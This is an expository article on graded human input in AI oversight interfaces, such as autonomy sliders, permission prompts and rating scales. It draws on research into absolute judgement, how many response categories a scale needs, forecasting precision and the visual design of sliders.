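# Graded human input and the design of AI oversight interfaces

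## What a graded control input is, and where AI oversight asks for one

A graded control input is a human response to a machine that can take several ordered values, such as a slider's position or a rating from one to seven. People who oversee AI systems give graded input when they score a model's answers, or when they decide how far an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as an email account or a web browser) may go before it must check with them. Designers of these controls usually assume that the responses express real differences of degree, but people may just be answering yes or no on a longer scale. Only experiments and usage data can show which is true.

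Suppose a user gives an agent access to her email and finds a slider in its settings that runs from "ask me everything" to "act freely". *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent that wrote messages for people at three settings, which show what the ends and middle of such a slider can mean. At the lowest setting, the agent needed the person's explicit approval or edits before it sent anything. At the highest, it ran the whole conversation and people could only watch. At the middle setting, it did most of the work alone and turned to the person when it detected a risk. The user with the slider must also choose the setting herself. If the slider runs from 0 to 10 and she leaves it at 7, it is not obvious what the 7 means, either to her or to the agent.

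A binary input has two values. The usual example in AI oversight is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. Stepped and continuous inputs are both graded. A stepped input has a limited number of ordered positions. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight five-point sliders. A continuous input can stop anywhere in its range. *RESPOND* (2026) describes a voice agent with two continuous sliders from 0 to 1, one for the intensity of its backchannels (listener sounds such as "mm-hm") and one for how aggressively it claims its turn to speak. A slider on a screen is only approximately continuous, since a track 200 pixels wide has about 200 positions, but the user sees no steps.

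The idea of setting an AI system's freedom on a continuous control spread with the phrase "autonomy slider", from Andrej Karpathy's 2025 keynote *Software Is Changing (Again)*. Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, said that good AI applications have such a slider, which lets users choose how much autonomy to give up for the task at hand. His own examples, however, offer separate modes with nothing between them. In Cursor, a code editor, the user can accept completions while typing, ask for changes to a selected passage, ask for changes to a whole file, or let the agent work on the entire project. Perplexity, a search service, offers a quick search, research and "deep research". Wang's notes on the slides, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), add Tesla's Autopilot, from Level 1 to Level 4. Karpathy says Tesla automated more and more of the driving over the years he worked there,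 so in that case the manufacturer set the level of autonomy rather than the driver.

Others who took up the phrase used it just as loosely. In *Autonomy Sliders*, the newsletter writer andrewships proposed a formal definition that allows a "continuous or discrete spectrum", then listed "continuous spectrum" as a key property and again used the modes of Cursor and Perplexity as examples. In these accounts, the slider is mostly a metaphor for a short menu. *Autonomy Sliders* also traces the idea back to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation.

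A designer can learn little about the answers people give with a control by counting its positions. Resolution is the number of levels an observer can still tell apart after allowing for noise. If a user would put the same agent at 6, 8 and 7 on three successive days with no change in her opinion of it, then 7 and 8 are in practice one level. Reliability is how closely her answers agree when she judges the same case again. Validity is whether the input tracks what its designers want it to track, and answers can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, someone who is tired of interruptions may put every agent at 10 every time, and a designer would be wrong to read that 10 as trust in the agent.

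### From the judgement to the behaviour

The user's opinion of her agent passes through several stages before it affects what the agent does with her mail, and its degree can be lost at any of them.

Before setting a slider, a user must have a judgement that comes in degrees. She may trust the agent to file newsletters but not to answer clients, and a single slider position can't record that difference. Or she may have only a vague sense that the agent is fairly good, because people can distinguish only a limited number of levels when they judge one thing shown alone.

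Next she has to place "fairly good" on the scale. A colleague with the same opinion might choose 9 where she chose 7, because he tends to use the ends of any scale, a habit known as a response style. The wording of the positions matters too. The numbers have no fixed meaning, so two people who both answer "3" on different scales may have agreed to quite different things. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers draw the line on AI autonomy, level 3 of 5 covers AI that works under the developer's approval. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), an experiment with supply-chain agents, level 3 of 5 has the agent take the lead and consult the user.

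She then moves her finger, which stops at 8 on a small screen, and she either corrects it or decides that it is near enough. This stage causes little trouble for a setting that she chooses once. It causes more when a person steers a machine from moment to moment and has no time to correct errors.

The software can divide the scale into modes, such as 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10. A 4 and a 7 then have the same effect, but a slip of the finger from 7 to 8 changes the mode. If the system is a language model, the number can go directly into its instructions. *From Fixed to Flexible* inserted the current slider values into the chatbot's prompt with every message and defined the behaviour for each of the five points. Without such definitions, the model has to interpret "4 out of 5" itself.

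Different instructions can produce the same behaviour. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, the agent at level 4 may consult the user only in risky or pre-specified situations or when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, and at level 5 the user only watches. If none of these situations arose, the agent would behave the same way at both levels.

According to information theory, later processing in a chain of this kind cannot add information about the original input. A slider with a hundred positions is therefore no more useful than a two-position switch if the user's opinion has only two degrees or the software has only two modes. The software might still make a good guess at what she wanted from how often she has corrected the agent before, but that extra information comes from her corrections, not from the slider.

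### How much an input can carry

Entropy puts a number on how much variety there is in a set of answers. Its formula is

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the share of answers that fall on a given position, and the sum runs over all positions that people use. The result is in bits, and one bit is what an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer can carry. If people use all eleven positions of the slider equally often, each p is 1/11 and the sum comes to log2 11, or about 3.46 bits. If they use only the two ends, half of them at 0 and half at 10, H is 1 bit, and a switch would have served as well. If nine in ten choose 10 and the rest choose 0, H drops to 0.47 bits. If nobody moves the slider from its starting value, it is zero.

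Entropy does not depend on where on the scale the answers lie. A crowd split evenly between 5 and 6 also has an entropy of 1 bit, though neither answer is extreme.

The 3.46 bits from the slider's eleven positions is also only an upper limit. A person who moved the slider at random would produce all 3.46 bits and tell the system nothing about their judgement. The information that answers carry about the judgements behind them is the entropy of the answers minus the entropy that remains when the judgement stays the same. Suppose that each answer is equally likely to land on the position the person had in mind, the one below it or the one above it. The noise is then log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, which leaves about 1.87 bits (ignoring complications at the two ends of the scale). A noiseless control would need between three and four positions to carry that much.

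### Where AI oversight asks for degrees

Developers train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rater may pick the better of two answers, give a thumbs up or down, or give a score. If the training uses the score as a quantity, a rater who gives only 1s and 7s affects the model differently from one who uses the whole scale, even if the two would agree on which answers are good.

The autonomy setting is a lasting choice of how much an AI system may do before it must ask. Researchers commonly describe it in levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five by the user's remaining role, from operator to observer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses a similar scale and places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3. A user cannot necessarily select every level on such a scale. According to the same survey,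 Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet carry out a task on their own once prompted, and the user has no way to take part while they run.

The remaining case is judging single actions, where how risky an action looks is a matter of degree but the answer is usually binary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through a simulated day with an assistant that performed 18 actions as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. One group allowed or denied each action. A second group saw a prompt only when the assistant was unsure. A third group set standing rules beforehand, which the assistant followed automatically or used to decide when to ask. A user who approves 19 out of 20 prompts gives an average of 0.29 bits per answer, well below the one-bit maximum for a binary choice.

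The Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and reports that the major platforms have moved beyond simple approve-or-reject gates. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, requests confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject an action. These schemes are graded, but designers do most of the grading by deciding which actions belong in which tier, and the person reviewing an action still chooses between two or three options.

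### Extremes, defaults, middles and usable degrees

One hypothesis about these controls is that people give only extreme answers, which would make a slider work like a switch. Alternatively, people may leave a control wherever it starts, or choose the middle because it is easy to defend. Or they may give usable degrees under the right conditions, such as when the positions have clear labels and there is something to compare the case with. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every control or every person.

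The hypotheses are hard to tell apart. A cluster of answers at both ends of the scale isn't evidence of a crude rater if the cases were themselves extreme. Most people would rightly let an agent look up the weather and refuse to let it delete a company's records, so a test needs cases in between. If a slider starts at 5 and people leave it there, they may have stayed at the default or chosen the middle, and telling which requires repeating the test with a different starting point, such as 2.

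An average can also hide disagreement. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people, most of them living in Germany, chose the level of autonomy they wanted an AI agent in a car to have for various functions. The averages ran from 0.53 for starting a movie to 2.77 for a weather update, so the group did not give the same answer for every function. The average of 1.48 for overtaking the vehicle ahead could reflect moderate opinion, with about half of the respondents choosing 1 and half choosing 2, or a split between near opposites, with about half choosing 0 and half choosing 3.

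*You Shall Not Pass!* classifies 1,535 responses from developers by the highest level of autonomy that each accepted. In all three categories of technical work, such as development and infrastructure, the median was 3 on a scale of 5. A habit of marking the midpoint is a poor explanation for this result, because the researchers assigned the levels themselves. In design and human-facing work, most participants stopped at level 2. One of them seems to have had a considered reason for accepting only a low level of autonomy, explaining that ambiguous or high-stakes decisions need human intuition and accountability.

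All of this depends on the difference between capacity, which is what a person can do with a graded control when asked to try, and habit, which is what she does with it when left to herself. Industrial psychologists make the same distinction between maximum and typical performance. They use "maximum performance" only for short periods when people know they are being watched and have been told to do their best. In the study of supermarket cashiers that began this research, speed during timed observations poorly predicted speed over ordinary shifts.

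Experiments with AI controls mostly resemble the timed observations. The six people in the pilot study of *RESPOND* were encouraged to play with the sliders and could notice the effect at once, so their behavior does not show whether they would have used the sliders at home. Participants in the 18-action permission study were asked to answer carefully during a session of about 15 minutes, an instruction that users do not get when they reach the fortieth prompt of a working day. Usage data have the opposite weakness. If nine in ten users keep the default setting, that is poor evidence that they could not have chosen a better one, since many may never have opened the settings page.

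## How many levels of a quantity people can tell apart

In the early 1950s, psychologists began to measure how many levels of a quantity people can tell apart, using tones, lines and salt water. Their standard experiment tests absolute judgement, in which a person is given one stimulus at a time and names its level without another to compare it with. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected the results.

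Pollack's experiment on pitch is typical. He chose a set of tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, spaced in equal ratios, and gave each a number. The listener heard one tone, answered with a number and then learned the right answer. Pollack repeated this with larger sets. Listeners never confused tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four. With five or more tones they were often wrong, and with fourteen they made many mistakes.

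To turn such mistakes into a measure of capacity, the experimenter counts them in a confusion table. Here is an invented one, for a listener who hears each of four tones 100 times:

| Tone played | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The information that the answers carry about the tones is their mutual information:

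I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) log2 [ p(s,r) / (p(s) p(r)) ]

where p(s,r) is the share of all trials that fall in one cell, p(s) is the share with that tone and p(r) the share with that answer. The fraction compares how often a tone and an answer occur together with how often they would coincide by chance. In this table, chance alone would put 1/16 of the trials in every cell. Each cell with 80 trials holds 0.2 of the total, so it adds 0.2 × log2 3.2, or 0.336 bits. Each cell with 60 adds 0.189 bits, each of the six cells with 20 takes away 0.016, and the empty cells count for nothing. The sum is 0.95 bits. The listener is right 70% of the time on a four-step scale, yet conveys slightly less than an error-free yes or no.

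Mutual information measures how consistently a listener's answers correspond to the tones, whether or not the answers are correct. A listener who always applied the four tones' labels in reverse order would be wrong every time but would still convey the full 2 bits.

### Limits across the senses

As Pollack added tones, the information in the answers rose to about 2 bits and then levelled off near 2.5. Since 2 to the power of 2.5 is a little under 6, his listeners could sort tones into about six classes without error, however many tones he used. Miller found similar ceilings elsewhere:

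| Quantity judged | Capacity in bits | Equivalent error-free levels |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of an arc (chord constant, brief view) | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Length of a line (5-second view) | 3.0 | 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 10 |

Over all the quantities Miller reviewed, the mean was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels. Musicians with absolute pitch are among the exceptions. They can identify 50 or 60 notes, and Miller admits that he cannot explain this. Even the lowest of these figures is well above one bit, or two levels, so if people do use only two levels when they rate an AI system, it is not because they are generally unable to make finer judgements.

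The pointer result matters for sliders, because a slider is a pointer on a line. People can read a slider's position more finely than they can judge most of the things they might use it to report. In their pointer experiment, Hake and Garner let some observers answer with any number from 0 to 100 and limited others to the positions that actually occurred. Both groups conveyed about the same amount of information.

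The evidence suggests that these limits do not come from the ear or the eye. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, reviewed experiments that varied the spacing of the stimuli. Once people can tell neighbouring tones apart in pairs, moving the tones further apart hardly helps people identify them. In one experiment, people made almost the same errors with a set of tones from 420 to 563 hertz as with a set from 363 to 652 hertz. People can identify two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when those are the only options, but find it hard when the same two are part of a larger set. They also do better at the ends of a range than in the middle, partly because at an end they can only err in one direction. Practice usually brings small gains, although at least one study found a larger effect.

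### More than one dimension

People can tell apart only about six or seven levels of a single quantity, yet they recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. Miller attributed this to faces and words differing in many ways at once. Observers who located a dot in a square conveyed 4.6 bits, which is more than the 3.25 for a pointer on a line but less than the 6.5 that two independent judgements of position would have given. For pitch and loudness together, the figure was 3.1 bits, less than the 4.8 that the separate capacities add up to.

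Pollack and Ficks used tones that varied in six features, including frequency, duration and the direction they came from. Each feature had five possible values, so there were 15,625 different tones. Listeners rated every feature separately and conveyed a total of 7.2 bits, equivalent to sorting the tones into about 150 categories without error. Each rating was crude, averaging only 1.2 bits. When the tones had eight features with two possible values each, the total was 6.9 bits. Several rough answers about different aspects of a thing can therefore convey far more information than one careful answer about a single aspect.

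Additional features help even when they are redundant. When size, brightness and hue varied together, observers conveyed 4.1 bits, compared with about 2.7 when only one varied.

### Why comparison is easier

A listener who cannot tell whether a tone is the fifth or the sixth of ten can usually tell immediately that it is higher than the previous one. Stewart and colleagues report that people's estimates of magnitude typically vary about a hundred times as much as their judgements of whether two stimuli differ. Comparing two stimuli does not require a lasting internal scale, but naming a level seems to, and memory for pitch decays quickly, even over a silent interval.

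Stewart and colleagues proposed that people do without the ruler even when they name levels. In their relative judgement model, the listener takes the right answer for the previous tone and adds the difference he has just heard:

answer = previous right answer + D/λ + noise

D is the perceived difference between the two tones, which depends on the logarithm of their ratio, and λ is the difference that the listener treats as one step. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds four steps higher, the listener answers 8. The noise causes more errors when more answers are possible. In a set of ten, a higher tone has six possible answers after a 4 but only four after a 6, so the same noise causes fewer errors after the 6.

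The model also explains why, throughout these experiments, people's answers lean towards the previous stimulus and slightly away from those before it. In the model, part of the previous difference between tones carries over into the present one. That difference is the previous tone minus the one before it, so adding part of it shifts the answer towards the previous tone and away from the earlier one.

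To see all these effects together, Stewart and colleagues had 120 students each identify 840 tones from sets of six, eight or ten, and showed them the right answer after each response. The students' answers conveyed about the same amount of information for all three set sizes. Only 1.2% of answers placed a tone on the wrong side of the previous one. When a tone from a set of ten came twice in a row, students identified the second one correctly more than 98% of the time.

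Some of the strongest support comes from an earlier experiment in which Stewart and Chater switched at random between pure tones and hisses while people judged loudness. After a switch, the previous sound influenced people's answers less. If the previous sound only biased an absolute judgement, reducing its influence should have made people more accurate, but they became less accurate.

Other results fit the model less well. When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set from one day to the next, people's judgements leaned towards the previous day's scale, so they must have kept some absolute memory overnight. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model does not predict how long people take to answer. They also found that people are more accurate after a large jump, which the model could reproduce only by fitting other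 effects less well. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this gain in accuracy when fitted to individual trials, but conceded that it underestimates the size of the gain. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two later experiments as further evidence against the relative account. The mechanism is still unresolved, but it is well established that recent cases influence the next answer.

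That influence matters more without feedback. Stewart and colleagues assume that a listener who isn't told the right answer uses his own last answer as the reference for the next, including any error in it. Someone scoring a long run of AI responses resembles this listener more than Pollack's, since there is usually no correct score to reveal. If she scores one mediocre response too high, she may also score the next one too high.

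### How many response categories are worth offering

Ratings of everyday experience lead to a similar number. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five aspects, such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven scales presented in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 positions, one of each length, and on the other people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. Participants also rated each scale out of 100 for convenience and expressiveness.

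| Positions | Retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | "Quick to use" | Lets people express feelings adequately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

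Reliability was highest for the scales with eight and nine positions, and both were significantly more reliable than the 101-point scale. Validity, measured by correlation with the overall rating, did not differ significantly between the scales. Taking ease, speed and expressiveness together, people liked the 10-point scale best, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales.

The two-point scale does surprisingly well on everything except expressiveness. But for the validity test, Preston and Colman added up the ratings of the five aspects, and five yes-or-no answers give a total with six possible values, so a single thumbs up might not do as well. The design may also have made the scales look more alike than they are, because everyone rated the same visit on all eleven scales in one sitting and could remember an earlier answer and convert it. The overall rating also came from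 the same questionnaire.

In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) similarly recommended at least four categories and found little to gain beyond seven. They also warned that people introduce new errors if they have more options than they can tell apart.

Pain researchers usually recommend somewhat more levels. In 1994, Jensen, Turner and Romano studied how many levels a pain scale needs for patients with chronic pain. According to San Diego State University's *Measures Registry*, a catalogue of questionnaires, scales with 11 and 21 points measured pain about as well as the original 101-point version. The researchers preferred the shorter scales because patients would presumably find them easier to understand. A patient who answers only in multiples of ten uses just 11 of the 101 levels anyway.

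The right number of levels also depends on who is answering. *How many response levels do children distinguish on faces scales* reports a study of 76 children who rated pictures of painful situations by choosing a face. The four- and five-year-olds could distinguish only two levels, while the six- and seven-year-olds could distinguish all three levels on the scale.

### Evidence for finer judgement

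Results from a forecasting tournament seem to suggest the opposite. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project collected probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 of these forecasts, from 1,832 people who had each made at least 25 in a tournament year. They wanted to know whether intelligence analysts lose anything by writing "likely" instead of an exact percentage.

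They tested whether making the forecasts coarser reduced accuracy. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into two, three or seven bins, which correspond to ways of expressing uncertainty in foreign policy analysis: phrases such as "we judge" (two bins), levels of confidence (three) and the official list of probability words (seven). Coarsening consistently reduced accuracy, even with seven bins. It could have improved scores if the forecasters had been overconfident, by making their forecasts less extreme. The loss of accuracy did not depend on a particular scoring rule or on forecasts already close to 0 or 100%.

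Ordinary forecasters lost accuracy too, though less than the best forecasters, and Friedman and colleagues concluded that a broad range of people can use numerical precision reliably. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, wrote in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events.

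A small calculation makes it clear why rare events suffer. A common penalty for forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 3% chance. If she reports 3%, her expected penalty is 0.029. With seven equal bins, her forecast moves to the middle of the lowest bin, about 7%, and the expected penalty rises by about 6%. With two bins, her forecast moves to 25%, and the expected penalty is more than two and a half times what it was at 3%.

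Forecasters can reason their way to a number, whereas a tone gave Pollack's listeners nothing comparable to reason about. A forecaster can start from how often similar events have happened, adjust for the news and return to her estimate later. The forecasting project also gave a random group an hour of training in such methods and had some people work in teams. Scoring gives a forecaster a further reason to care whether she says 3% or 7%, at least if she knows that the difference will count. Feedback alone can't explain why forecasters made finer distinctions, because Pollack's listeners learned the right answer after every tone, while a forecaster might have to wait months. Practice isn't enough to explain it either, since it usually helps little with tones.

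The two bodies of evidence also measure different things. Miller's figures describe how well a single answer identifies a level, while Friedman and colleagues asked whether the finer digits improved average accuracy over hundreds of thousands of forecasts. Finer digits can improve the average even if each forecast is very noisy.

For the same reason, a six-position control is not necessarily ideal for someone who can tell six levels apart, because rounding adds error to the person's own. Suppose someone's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 scatter around her opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the control rounds them to steps of width w, the total error is roughly √(10² + w²/12). Eleven positions, with steps of 10, raise the error from 10 to 10.4. Seven positions raise it to 11.1, and three raise it to 17.6. Going beyond seven to eleven positions would therefore help a person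 this inconsistent very little, which fits Preston and Colman's results. A more consistent judge would benefit from finer steps.

### Risk and quality

An experimenter cannot present a risk of exactly 4 out of 10 the way Pollack could play a particular tone, because risk and quality have no single physical scale. Without a list of true levels, the experimenter cannot build a confusion table, so Miller's 2.6 bits cannot simply be applied to ratings of risk or quality. Showing a rater the same case twice can still test reliability, but a rater who consistently rewards long answers would easily pass that test.

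Both also combine several things. An AI system's answer may be accurate but badly written, and an action may be unlikely to go wrong but impossible to undo. The experiments with tones that varied in many features suggest that people can take in more about such cases than about a single pitch. A single overall score loses much of this, and two people who notice the same faults may give different scores because they weigh them differently. Separate questions about accuracy and clarity, or about likelihood and harm, would probably keep more of the judgement, even with only two or three positions each. Showing a familiar example beside the new case would give people something to compare it with, although the evidence here that comparison helps comes from much simpler material.

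Probability is the part of risk that people can learn to judge on a fine scale, because they can eventually check their estimates against what happened. Some philosophers and economists have doubted that a one-off event can have a probability, an objection that Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace to Mill and Keynes. The tournament got round this in practice by scoring many one-off forecasts together. A company could do the same with a question such as "how likely is it that you will want to reverse this action?" if it recorded which actions users later reversed. The quality of an essay or a piece of advice often can't be checked against a later event, so a rater who gives it 7 may never find out whether that score was too high.

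## How people place a judgement on a slider or rating scale

The number a person gives an AI agent depends on her opinion of it, but also on the design of the control and how she tends to use scales.

### Markings on the track

Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) studied sliders with about 2,000 people and 250,000 trials in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*. In their main task, people saw a shade of grey and marked how black it was on a line from white to black. The 50 greys were evenly spaced to the eye, and each person rated every grey four times on one version of the slider. The versions differed only in how they looked. On every version, the pointer moved along 600 pixels without snapping to marks.

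Evenly spaced greys should produce evenly spread answers. A badly adjusted screen might shift everything towards black, but it would not make answers pile up at particular points on the track. The researchers therefore measured bias as unevenness. They divided the track into 100 bins, counted the answers in each and calculated

bias = √[ (1/N) Σ (d − m)² ]

where d is the difference between the count in one bin and the count in the bin before it, m is the mean of these differences and N is the number of bins. They left out the two end points. The black end received about ten times its share of answers on most designs, but the software also recorded any click beyond the end of the track as a click on the end itself, so the pile-up is poor evidence that people prefer extremes.

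Answers clustered strongly at tick marks. With five ticks, the middle of the track received more than 5.5 times as many answers as it would have if answers were spread evenly, compared with only a small bump there without ticks. Short, thin ticks, which the researchers had feared nobody would notice, attracted answers as much as heavy ones did. With 21 ticks the spikes were smaller, but answers were still clearly less even than on a plain line. Labels without ticks produced weaker clusters. When the slider displayed its current value as a percentage, answers gathered at round numbers such as 10, 50 and 75. The wide spread in the results suggests that some people rounded much more than others.

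One marked design avoided most of this bias. It divided the track into solid bands of alternating light and dark grey, with boundaries where an 11-tick slider would have its marks. Answers were spread about as evenly as on the plain line, and another 80 participants produced similar results. When the bands were only outlined, the bias came back. The researchers suspect that solid bands draw attention to areas instead of edges.

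In a second experiment, people had to find an exact percentage, such as 32%, on the track. The slider that displayed its value was the most precise but one of the slowest. People took 3.2 seconds with 11 unlabelled ticks, because they had to count them, and 2.5 seconds when the ticks had labels. Some miscounted and landed almost exactly ten points from the target. On a slider with labels at every quarter, people placed 54 about 1.7 points too high and 69 about 2.9 points too low, in both cases too far from the nearest label.

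Matejka and colleagues recommend the banded track with labels only at its ends to keep bias low, and a displayed value where precision matters most. Users express an opinion when they set an autonomy slider, and few have a figure like 73 in mind, so a displayed value would mainly give them round numbers to aim at. Ticks are easier to justify if the software has only three modes, because a mark at the centre of each mode would pull users towards settings that actually differ.

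Judging shades of grey is very different from giving an opinion about software, but the researchers found a similar level of bias when 160 people rated how suitable profile pictures were as corporate headshots.

### The starting position and the drag

Participants in those experiments clicked on the track, and no handle appeared until the cursor came near it. Most sliders show a handle from the start, and the user drags it. In *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), Brucks and Levav tested whether the dragging itself affects people's judgements.

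Earlier comparisons of sliders with other scales did not separate the effect of moving a slider from the effect of its starting value. In an experiment by Liu and Conrad, for example, people who used a slider were more likely to choose its starting value than people who typed a number into an empty box. Brucks and Levav removed this difference by using sliders and radio buttons (the round buttons of an online form) that offered the same eight positions and started on a zero that was not a permitted answer. In their first study, 5,426 people answered questions about their personality, moral judgements and how much they would pay for things. The average answer was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with the buttons.

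When the slider started on the right, people's answers shifted to the right. The effect also appeared when the options had no order, which rules out the explanation that sliders make the distances between numbers look different. It disappeared when people clicked directly on the slider's track instead of dragging. People who dragged touched the scale sooner, and eye tracking showed that they looked relatively more at the options near the slider's starting point. Brucks and Levav conclude that people decide while they drag, considering each option as they pass it, which gives the early ones a better chance of being chosen.

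The effect is small, averaging 0.154 standard deviations across all the studies, which had 22,722 participants in total. It would hardly matter to one user choosing a setting for her agent, but a company that moved the handle's starting point and compared average settings before and after could mistake the effect for a change in users' opinions.

Some participants swiped the slider's handle straight to one end without considering the options on the way. Stanford University's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* (2025) reports that this surprised the researchers, who called it "whipping". Brucks explains that these people knew at once that they wanted the end of the scale. An extreme answer given this way may reflect a firm opinion, and a designer who records the movement as well as the final value could distinguish it from a slow drag to the same place.

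Results are less consistent when the starting position is a valid answer. *Exploring Slider vs. Categorical Response Formats in Web-Based Surveys* (Roster, Lucianetti and Albaum, 2015) describes a field experiment by Sellers that compared sliders with radio buttons. Sliders that started at the top produced higher scores than the buttons, and sliders that started in the middle produced more middle answers. But sliders that started at the bottom also produced higher scores. In their own experiment with Italian business managers, Roster and colleagues found no significant difference between sliders and radio buttons.

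Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) found in *Sliders for the Smart* that people avoided a slider's starting position. Their 779 participants rated two ideas for health products on seven points, half using a slider whose handle started in the middle and the rest using buttons. Slider users gave fewer middle ratings, even though leaving the handle alone counted as one. For the first product, 10.5% of slider users gave a middle rating, compared with 15.8% of button users. For the second, the figures were 11.6% and 21.0%. People may have thought they had to move the handle for their answer to count. Designers therefore can't assume that a default always attracts answers. It is safer to start without a handle or to require a first touch, so that the software doesn't record an ignored question as a middle rating.

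The title of that paper refers to education. Twenty slider users abandoned the survey during the experiment, against three button users. The difference was significant among people without a degree (10 of 220 against 2 of 231) but not among people with one (4 of 165 against 1 of 156). Slider users gave up several times as often as button users in both groups, however, and the numbers are too small to show that sliders are especially hard for less educated people. The sliders were also small Java programs, tested in December 2001. Participants took 35 seconds with them and 16 with the buttons, and the researchers could not tell how much of the difference was loading time. The experiment is a reason to test a slider on people with different levels of education, but it is weak evidence of how they would manage with a modern one.

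Using a finger on a touchscreen adds further error. In *Investigating the Effect of Orientation and Visual Style on Touchscreen Slider Performance*, Colley, Mayer and Henze (2019) asked 20 people to set a phone slider to every whole number from 0 to 100 on each of four designs. Participants could correct a setting as often as they liked before confirming it, and the phone praised them when they came close, but they hit the exact number in 13.4% of trials. Some errors were systematic. On average, participants set targets between 70 and 95 too low, especially on sliders with a round handle, where they also set low targets too high. The researchers think people judge the gap between the edge of the handle and the end of the track, so the handle's width distorts their aim. A horizontal bar without a handle was more accurate on average but slower.

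The average offsets stayed below four points out of 100. With an offset that small, someone who aimed at the centre of 8 on a slider with eleven positions would still land on 8. Errors of this size matter mainly near the boundary between two modes, and software could correct the systematic part of the error.

### Habits that people bring to every scale

Response styles include extreme responding, a preference for the ends of any scale, and midpoint responding, a preference for the centre. Another common style is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. Round-number responding, in which a person uses only values such as 50 or 75 on a fine scale, is easier to recognise because the missing values stand out in the data.

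Psychologists can represent extreme responding with a simple formula. Henninger, Vanhasbroeck and Tuerlinckx (2025), in *Affect dynamics or response bias?*, used it to simulate how the same feelings would look in the answers of different people:

answer = tanh(A × feeling)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and A is the strength of the person's tendency to give extreme responses. Suppose two users both feel 0.5 on the positive side about an agent. The first has an A of 0.5, so her answer is 0.24, or about 6.2 on a slider from 0 to 10. The second has an A of 3, so her answer is 0.91, or about 9.5. If the second user's feeling then rises to 0.8 and later to 1, her slider answers are 9.9 and 10.0. Further changes in her opinion hardly show, which is called saturation.

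People's response styles are partly stable over time. In *The stability of individual response styles* (2010), the same people answered two online questionnaires a year apart that had no questions in common. The study found an important stable component in extreme responding, midpoint responding, and the tendencies to agree and to disagree. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016), which used a German panel, attributed between 49% and 59% of the variation in extreme responding and the tendency to agree at a given time to a lasting trait. The remaining variation is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a person's style once and correct for it for years. Even within one questionnaire, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) found that agreeing and extreme responding were largely but not completely consistent.

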